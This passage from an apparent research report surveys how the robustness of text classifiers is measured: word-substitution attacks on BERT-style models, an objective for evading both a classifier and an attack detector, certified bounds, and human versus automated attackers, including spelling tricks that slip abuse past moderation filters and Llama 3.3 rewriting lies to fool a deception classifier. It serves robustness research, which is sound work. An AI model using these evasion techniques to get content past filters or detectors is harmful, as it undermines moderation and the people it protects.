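The double perturbation changed an average of only 1.3 words in the convolutional network's test sentences before the synonym swap, but even a few changes allow many variants. In a related experiment, 34 test sentences produced 2.3 million variants with up to three changed words, or about 68,000 each. If a classifier failed at random on one in 68,000 variants, about 63% of sentences would still have at least one failing variant. A 96% success rate therefore shows that failures are easy to find near almost every test sentence, but they may still be rare among the variants.

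Some of these failures are also invalid. People judged 100 successful cases and found that the synonym swap kept the sentiment in 71% of them, compared with 85% for the same swap in the original test sentences. Multiplying 96% by 71% suggests that about 68% of test sentences have a valid failure nearby. This rough estimate could be too low, since the search again stopped at the first success.

#### Averaging over words

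Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, propose a measure called $\rho$ that tries every word in the classifier's vocabulary. For each word $w$, let $\kappa(w)$ be the share of correctly classified sentences whose prediction changes when $w$ replaces one of their words, in at least one position. Then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|}\sum_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \kappa(w)$$

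where $\mathcal{W}$ is the vocabulary. A classifier with a $\rho$ of 90% keeps its prediction for 90% of all pairs of a sentence and a word, wherever the word goes.

Computing $\rho$ exactly for BERT took 115 hours on a GPU for MR and 197 hours for AG News. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a faster search that tries the most promising replacements first and stops after a run of failures. This search can miss replacements that change the prediction but never counts one that doesn't, so its result is an upper bound on $\rho$. It gave 86.4% for MR, compared with an exact value of 83.8%, and 91.5% for AG News, compared with 90.9%.

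An attack can succeed very often even when $\rho$ is high, because $\rho$ is an average and an attacker needs only one word that works. BERT's $\rho$ on MR was 86.4%, but an attack restricted to single-word changes succeeded on 93.5% of the test reviews that BERT had classified correctly. Training against such changes raised $\rho$ to 99.8%, but the attack still succeeded on 61.8%. In a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, the remaining 0.2% is 60 words per sentence. Moreover, the 99.8% was measured on training sentences, and $\rho$ was only 83.1% on test sentences.

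$\rho$ is also biased in the opposite direction, because it doesn't measure whether the new sentence is fluent or keeps the original meaning. If an attacker replaces "wonderful" with "terrible" and the classifier correctly changes its answer, $\rho$ counts the change as an error, so even a perfect classifier would score below 100%.

### Attacks that ignore a detector

Some defences put a detector in front of the classifier to reject edited texts. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, argue that an attack should get past the detector to count as successful. Let $f$ be the classifier, $d$ the detector, $y$ the original label, and $O(x')$ the label that people would give to the edited text. Their revised success rate counts an edit only if

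$$f(x') \neq y, \qquad d(x') = \text{real}, \qquad O(x') = y$$

The attack success rate is still calculated over the texts that the classifier got right before the attack. A detector that rejected every text would reduce this rate to zero, so the defence failure rate, the share of ordinary texts that the detector wrongly flags as attacks, is also reported.

Researchers trained a detector to tell original texts from versions edited by TextFooler, then ran five attacks on 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged whether the labels had changed, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%. On MNLI, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL was 94.9% by the usual formula but 6% by the new one. The detector wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary MNLI texts and 0.8% of AG News texts.

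Edits that changed the label explain part of the fall. TextFooler changed about 40% of labels on MNLI, as judged by GPT-4 and averaged over the 19 models. If the share was similar for GPT-2 XL, the detector must account for nearly 50 of the 89 points. The detector's task was easy because it was trained on TextFooler's edits. It also detected between 40% and 84% of the valid edits from other attacks on MNLI, except for BAE's, which it detected less often.

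The revised formula no longer counts invalid successes, but it makes the stopping problem worse. The attacks stop when the classifier's prediction changes, whether or not the detector would reject the edit. If that edit fails either of the new conditions, the attack counts as a failure, even though a longer search might have found an edit that met all three.

The 6% is therefore the success rate of an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Pintor and colleagues consider this a failed evaluation, because the attack is run against a simplified copy of the system and then has to transfer to the real one. They test for this failure by looking for edits that fool the copy but not the full system, as most of TextFooler's edits against GPT-2 XL appear to do.

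An attacker who targeted the detector as well would change the goal of the search. One possible score to minimise is

$$J(x') = \max\left(P_f(y \mid x') - \max_{k \neq y} P_f(k \mid x'),\; P_d(\text{attack} \mid x') - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $P_f$ and $P_d$ are the probabilities given by the classifier and the detector. $J$ falls below zero only when the classifier prefers a wrong label and the detector considers the text more likely real than edited. The search would continue until then, with a validity check on each success.

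No result for an adaptive attack accompanies the 6%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to the success rate of the best valid attack on the classifier alone. BAE's results suggest that the detector can miss edits unlike those in its training data, and adaptive attacks have defeated many detectors of edited images.

### Certified accuracy

Attacks can only give upper bounds on a classifier's accuracy. Certified accuracy approaches the problem from below. It is the share of test items for which the classifier is right and a mathematical proof shows that no combination of listed substitutions can change its answer. If $\mathcal{S}(x)$ is the set of all those combinations for text $x$, then

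$$\text{certified accuracy} \leq \text{true accuracy over } \mathcal{S} \leq \text{accuracy under an attack restricted to } \mathcal{S}$$

The true accuracy counts an item only if the classifier gives the original label to every text that the listed substitutions can produce from it. This figure lies between the accuracy measured under attack, which better attacks lower, and the certified accuracy, which better proofs raise. An attacker who keeps to the listed substitutions cannot push accuracy below the certified figure, even with full knowledge of the defence.

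Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, obtain such proofs by limiting how fast a model's outputs can change. A classifier represents each word as a vector, so a substitution shifts some of the input numbers. If $\delta_j$ is the shift in input number $j$, and $\mathcal{M}_{ij}$ is the most that output $i$ can change per unit of that shift, then

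$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \leq \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

Suppose the correct label has a score of 3 and the only other label has a score of 1. If the substitutions can change each score by at most 0.8, the correct label scores at least 2.2 and the other at most 1.8, so no substitution can change the prediction. If the limit is 1.2, the ranges overlap and the proof fails, although the prediction may still be correct under every substitution. Training reduces the values of $\mathcal{M}$ so that the proof succeeds for more texts.

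With this method, Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, about 16.7% better than interval bound propagation, an older method that tracks the range of possible values through each layer of a network. In 2026, *S-GBT* reported 90.7% on the Yahoo dataset, about 23.4% better than the 2025 method. It also limits how fast the model's sensitivity itself can change, and adds a second term to the bound:

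$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \leq \sum_j \mathcal{M}_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} \mathcal{T}_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ limits the second derivatives. For any given model, however, this bound is looser than the previous one, because $\mathcal{M}$ already covers every possible input and the added term cannot be negative. As printed, then, the formula doesn't explain the improvement. A more likely cause is that training with both limits produces smoother models. The models in the two studies are also much simpler than current language models: recurrent and convolutional networks, plus a state space model called S4 in the 2025 paper.

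The guarantee depends on the list of allowed substitutions. Both papers list each word's nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, but an attacker can choose other words. In the double-perturbation study, the genetic attack, which uses listed synonyms, succeeded on 23.0% of sentences against the convolutional network trained for guarantees. BAE, which can use words outside the list, succeeded on 64.4%.

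The list also contains invalid substitutions. Even in the original test sentences, people found that a single listed swap kept the sentiment in only 85% of cases, though some of the remaining 15% may be human error. If any combination in $\mathcal{S}(x)$ reverses the label, a classifier that always agrees with people cannot receive a certificate for that text. Such combinations are hard to avoid because a sentence with ten replaceable words, each with eight neighbours, has $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, versions.

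Certified accuracy is still a lower bound on accuracy over the valid edits in the set, because removing the invalid edits cannot add errors. A certified classifier must be wrong on edits that reverse the label, like the guaranteed digit classifier.

### Adaptive versions of the three measures

To compute an adaptive exact-match score, the attacker starts with a description of the complete system, including any detector, rewriting step and rule for turning outputs into labels. The attacker designs the search for that system, calibrates the system's confidence scores and tries several search methods. The system must withstand all of them, as well as edits that people find by hand and attacks that use only labels.

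If the system's answers are partly random, the attacker should repeat each apparent success to check that it wasn't luck. The researchers should also separate unreadable answers from wrong labels. Neither step removes invalid edits, so a stronger search may raise $R$ along with the number of valid successes and make the exact-match score less accurate.

To measure human-filtered accuracy against an adaptive attacker, researchers need a new set of edits for each classifier instead of a fixed set like *Adversarial GLUE*. The search for edits has to continue after every rejection. An automatic judge screens edits during the search, and people check the edits the search returns and a sample of those the judge rejected. If the search budget runs out before any edit to an item is accepted, the classifier is counted as having withstood the attack on that item. The paper reporting the score states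 the budget.

Counterfactual accuracy requires the largest change, because its usual test sets involve no search at all. They are also becoming easy: the best model that Gupta and colleagues tested got 95.7% of the edited IMDB reviews in the contrast set right. An adaptive version would look for the worst edit near each text instead of averaging over prepared ones:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = O(x')]$$

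Here $\mathcal{N}(x_i)$ contains the original text and all permitted edits, whether or not they change the label. The attacker has to search both for predictions that wrongly change and for predictions that wrongly stay the same. Current attacks usually search for only one of these errors at a time.

Every candidate needs a correct label, but using pairs reduces the labeling work, as in the double-perturbation study. If people agree that a swap preserves the label but the classifier's predictions differ, one prediction must be wrong. The same is true if they agree that the swap reverses the label but the predictions match. The attacker can search for such pairs automatically, so people need to judge only the swaps in the pairs it returns. If they reject a pair, the search should continue, as with human filtering.

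## Whether the scores predict robustness to human attackers

Most of the attackers so far have been programs, but spam filters and moderation systems face people, who can rewrite a whole message and notice what gets through. Scores under word substitution matter to the operators of these systems only if classifiers that score well also resist human attackers.

### People limited to word substitutions

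In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, people and programs attacked the same classifier, a RoBERTa model with 93.8% accuracy on IMDB. Forty-three crowdworkers attacked 170 reviews. They could replace individual words but not add or delete any. After each change they saw the new prediction, and the interface highlighted the words that most affected it.

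The workers changed the prediction on 86% of reviews when they could ignore the meaning, and on 48.8% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. Other people then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews. The last column gives the average number of queries for successful edits that kept the review's sentiment.

| Attacker | Changed the prediction | Successful edits that kept their sentiment | Queries |
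|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

Multiplying the first two percentages suggests that the crowdworkers found a valid adversarial example for about 28% of reviews and TextFooler for about 92%. These figures are rough because the sentiment comparison leaves out edits with an exactly neutral average rating. A classifier that does badly against TextFooler may still do much better against people who replace words by hand. Academic researchers with language-processing experience changed the prediction even less often than the crowdworkers did.

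The 10.9 queries exclude those needed to highlight the important words. Highlighting takes one query per word, or about 231 for an IMDB review of average length, so the workers' advantage over BAE and TextFooler was much smaller than it appears in the table.

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) analysed how the workers chose their words in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*. All the attackers tended to replace common words with rarer ones, but people did so least. The original word was typically about 1.8 times as common as its replacement in the human edits and about 12 times as common in TextFooler's. A defence that looks for unusually rare words could score well against TextFooler and still miss many human edits.

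People also chose replacements closer in meaning to the original words than every program except the genetic attack did, and they used more words that express sentiment. Like TextFooler and PSO, they made more of their changes near the beginning and end of a review.

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) describes human attackers as better than automated ones at preserving meaning. The sentiment ratings in the table suggest the opposite. The closer word pairs don't resolve this, because Mozes and colleagues analysed only edits that had preserved sentiment, which excluded the workers' failures. Their study also covered only one dataset and 170 human attacks.

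### Successive rounds of human attacks

People outside a laboratory can do more than replace words. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) let crowdworkers write their own attacks on inference models. Each worker received a passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's probabilities and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people checked the label of every hypothesis that fooled the model.

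After each round, the researchers trained stronger models on the new examples and had people attack those. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has three rounds.

| Round | Models attacked | Hypotheses that fooled the model | Fooled it and passed the check | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa models | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa models, more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

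People confirmed the intended label for about 62% of the apparent successes in round 1 and 49% in the later rounds, so human attacks need validity checks as much as automated ones do. The slight rise in the share of attempts that were confirmed successes in round 3 probably comes from new kinds of passage, such as news and fiction, because the share on Wikipedia passages alone fell to 6.9%.

BERT's resistance to one round of attacks carried over poorly to later rounds. After training on round 1, it scored 44.2% on new examples from that round, 32.6% on round 2 and 29.3% on round 3. Guessing would give about 33%.

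*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes four rounds in which 20 trained annotators tried to fool a RoBERTa hate speech classifier that was retrained between rounds. The share of texts that fooled the model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. The annotators were improving too, so the nearly equal rates in the last two rounds do not show that the model had stopped improving.

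From round 2 on, half of the texts were edited versions of other texts, with the label reversed. For example, an edit might change the target of a verbal attack from a group of people to "the local council". The annotators wrote these edits without seeing the model's predictions, so the later rounds combine live attacks with a counterfactual test.

A model trained only on round 1 had an F1 score of 92.2 on that round's test set, but 62.9, 47.7 and 52.4 on the test sets from rounds 2, 3 and 4. A good score against one set of human attacks doesn't guarantee a good score against the next, so a good score against synonym swaps probably doesn't guarantee a good score against human attacks either.

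### Training on imitated attacks

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on synthetic attacks prepares a classifier for human ones. They trained BERT on ordinary natural language inference data and the first round of ANLI, then continued training it on the synthetic attacks. They evaluated it on all three rounds, with rounds 2 and 3 held out of training.

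Some of the synthetic attacks were edits of round 1 examples by TextFooler and BERT-Attack. Others came from CT-GAN, a text generator that mostly copied phrases from the passages. The researchers also built two generators that imitate human attackers, both based on T5, a language model about as capable at inference as BERT:

- Direct imitation trains T5 to write a hypothesis like those of the round 1 attackers when given a passage and a label.
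- Imitation with controlled exploration (ICE) adds a small classifier that steers T5 towards the intended label after each word or piece of a word.

ICE often recombines phrases from earlier attacks. For example, it produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" from one hypothesis about population growth in Nassau County and another about the Crystal Mountain Resort. The table gives accuracy on the human attacks.

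| Synthetic examples added to training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Direct imitation of ordinary examples | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| ICE, imitating ordinary examples | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Direct imitation of round 1 attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
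| ICE, imitating round 1 attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Training on generated imitations of human attacks raised accuracy on both later rounds by 7 to 11 points. Imitations of ordinary examples helped much less or not at all, so more generated text alone does not explain the gain. Training on real attacks produced a gain of about the same size. A classifier trained on the real examples from rounds 1 and 2 was right on about 42% of round 2 and 38% of round 3.

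Training on word substitutions lowered accuracy on rounds 1 and 2. According to the paper's abstract, attacks that do not imitate people "degrade robustness", but accuracy on round 3 rose slightly, by 0.9 points with TextFooler and 1.9 with BERT-Attack. Even the best accuracy on the later rounds is only 7 to 10 points above guessing. The training also reduced accuracy on ordinary inference problems.

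The generator needs a fair number of human attacks to learn from. Direct imitation with 1,024 attacks raised accuracy to 36.5% on round 2 and 36.1% on round 3, but with 100, accuracy on both rounds was below that of the classifier trained without synthetic examples.

The evidence from hate speech is weaker. Sinha and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one. Training on ICE's imitations of round 2 raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 on that round, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 on round 3 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on round 4. The later gains are about as large as their standard errors. Direct imitation raised AUC to 0.84 on round 2 and slightly lowered it on the later rounds. TextFooler and BERT-Attack raised it by 0.02 on round 2 and not at all on the later rounds.

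#### Measures of attack quality

Researchers often prefer attacks that keep labels correct, frequently fool the classifier and produce texts similar to real ones. Sinha and colleagues checked whether these qualities identify the attacks most useful for training. They labelled 100 examples from each of three attack methods and calculated success rates using only those whose labels were still correct. The success rates below are for attacks on the classifier trained on round 1.

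| Method | Correct labels | Success rate | Round 2 accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | 39.1% |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | 43.4% |

Direct imitation was far more useful than TextFooler, even though TextFooler had more correct labels and a higher success rate. TextFooler's texts were also more similar to the round 2 attacks according to MAUVE, an automatic measure of the similarity between two collections of texts. The result is surprising because only 39% of direct imitation's labels were correct, which is only slightly better than random labelling with three possible labels. Sinha and colleagues say that the reason needs further investigation.

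The comparison of three methods shows that none of these qualities reliably predicts robustness, but the sample is too small to conclude that they have no predictive value. For example, ICE had the most correct labels and also gave the best result on round 2.

The same experiment allows a small test of whether scores under word substitution track resistance to human attackers. BERT's error rate on round 3 of the human attacks was 71% with no human attacks in its training data, 71% after training on round 1, and 62% after training on rounds 1 and 2. The TextFooler examples succeeded against these three versions 96%, 98% and 94% of the time. The TextFooler percentages fit a sample of 51 texts, so they differ by only one or two texts. Training on both rounds made the classifier better at handling human attacks but hardly changed its TextFooler score.

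#### The later rounds were not new attacks

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody attacked their improved classifiers. Rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI already existed, and people had written them to fool RoBERTa models, not the BERT classifiers in this experiment. In this report's terms, these rounds are fixed test sets.

People who attacked the new classifiers would probably look for different weaknesses. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that annotators will eventually settle on the kinds of reasoning hardest for the model they face. If so, the improvement of up to 11 points could shrink once attackers adapted. Measuring how much of it remains would require a new round of human attacks on both the old and new classifiers.

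### People and a language model attacking the same classifier

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (October 2026), Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues gave people and Llama 3.3 the same freedom to rewrite personal statements to fool a classifier. The classifier was ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, which they had trained to tell truthful statements from deceptive ones. It had originally labelled all the statements correctly with at least 80% confidence. Each attacker had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's prediction and confidence after each.

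The table gives the classifier's accuracy after 223 human attacks and 278 by Llama 3.3.

| Attacker | All statements | Truthful statements | Deceptive statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 48% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 | 46% | 96% | 9% |

Llama 3.3 and people have almost equal overall scores, but Llama 3.3's success depended on the direction of the attack. It made about nine in ten lies look truthful and almost never made a truthful statement look deceptive, while people succeeded about half the time in both directions. A researcher who tested truthful statements only with Llama 3.3 would have wrongly concluded that they were safe from attack.

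The language model sometimes fooled the classifier without being told to. When the researchers asked it only to paraphrase, with no mention of deception, its first version made 35.4% of lies look truthful, compared with 53.8% when they told it to fool the classifier. A classifier can therefore fail on texts that someone has rewritten for innocent reasons.

Readers cannot tell from a statement alone whether its author was lying, so raters could not label the statements as they do film reviews. Pfründer and colleagues instead asked raters whether each version followed realistically from a summary of the original, and excluded 70 of 293 human attacks and none of Llama 3.3's on that basis. In the earlier sentiment ratings, people also preserved the label less often than programs did, although their paper cites the crowdworker study as finding that human edits were valid more often.

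The experiment shows that an automated attacker's score can poorly predict a human attacker's, even when both follow the same instructions. It covers only one classifier and whole-text rewriting, so it does not compare people with TextFooler.

### The dispute over realistic attacks

Researchers disagree about which restrictions a realistic attack should obey. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) argues that practical attacks must go unnoticed and preserve grammar and meaning, since people and grammar checkers easily spot errors. Sinha and colleagues reply that real attackers don't have to write fluently or stay close to an original text.

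Each position suits some attackers. Fluency matters in a phishing email, but someone posting abuse only needs the target to understand the insult. Attackers may also have no original text to preserve, because they can write a new message each time.

For abuse, the two kinds of test can be compared directly. Suppose a word-level attack starts from an abusive comment $x$ and may use any edit in the set $\mathcal{N}(x)$. A valid success is a text $t$ for which

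$$t \in \mathcal{N}(x), \qquad f(t) = \text{acceptable}, \qquad O(t) = \text{abusive}$$

A person posting abuse needs to meet only the last two conditions. Every valid word-level success is therefore a text that a person could post, and the classifier fails on it no matter who wrote it. But if the search finds no such edit, the classifier may still accept many abusive texts outside $\mathcal{N}(x)$.

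Word-level tests also let researchers run the same attack on many classifiers. Because only a few words change, researchers can see which replacement altered the prediction. Human attacks are much slower to collect. In ANLI, each verified example took a writer nearly five minutes on average, not counting the checkers' time. But an automated attack may find failures that people would rarely produce, so its success rate doesn't estimate how often a classifier will fail in use.

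#### Content moderation

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes ANTHRO, a program that collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from texts people had written online and used them to attack classifiers. Human judges found that ANTHRO's edits preserved meaning better than TextBugger's and looked more like human writing.

*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) used spellings collected in this way to build a test set of online comments. It altered the word that most affected a toxicity classifier, for example changing "stupid" to "stuppppid" or "republicans" to "repubLIEcans". Crowdworkers approved 1,339 of 1,707 altered comments. The second example would fail most fluency checks, yet it adds an insult that readers understand at once. Four spelling correctors restored only 58% to 76% of the altered words.

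Published attacks on moderation systems go out of date, as fixed test sets do. Earlier researchers lowered Perspective API's toxicity score for an insulting comment from 0.84 to 0.20 by changing "idiot" to "idiiot". When Ye and colleagues submitted the altered comment to the API in 2022, it scored 0.88.

In this setting, human judges should reject only edits that no longer break the platform's rules, because abusers will gladly use ungrammatical ones.

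#### Attackers with tools

Human and automated attacks overlap in practice. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) notes that spammers already use software to produce many versions of a message. The paper describes an interface its authors built to show a person which words an automated attack would replace, and with what.

In one favourable film review, PWWS replaced "Blue" in "Pabst Blue Ribbon beer" with "disconsolate", which made no sense but led the classifier to label the review negative. A person then changed the phrase to "Pabst cheap beer", and the label was still negative.

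In a pilot with 532 examples, people helped by a word-level attack succeeded about as often as the automated attacks, while people working alone succeeded least often. The edits that people made or corrected also scored higher for grammar and plausibility. Wencong You and Daniel Lowd wrote and rated the examples themselves, so the result is preliminary. But a spammer who can query a filter could work the same way, using a word-level attack to find weak points and correcting the wording by hand.
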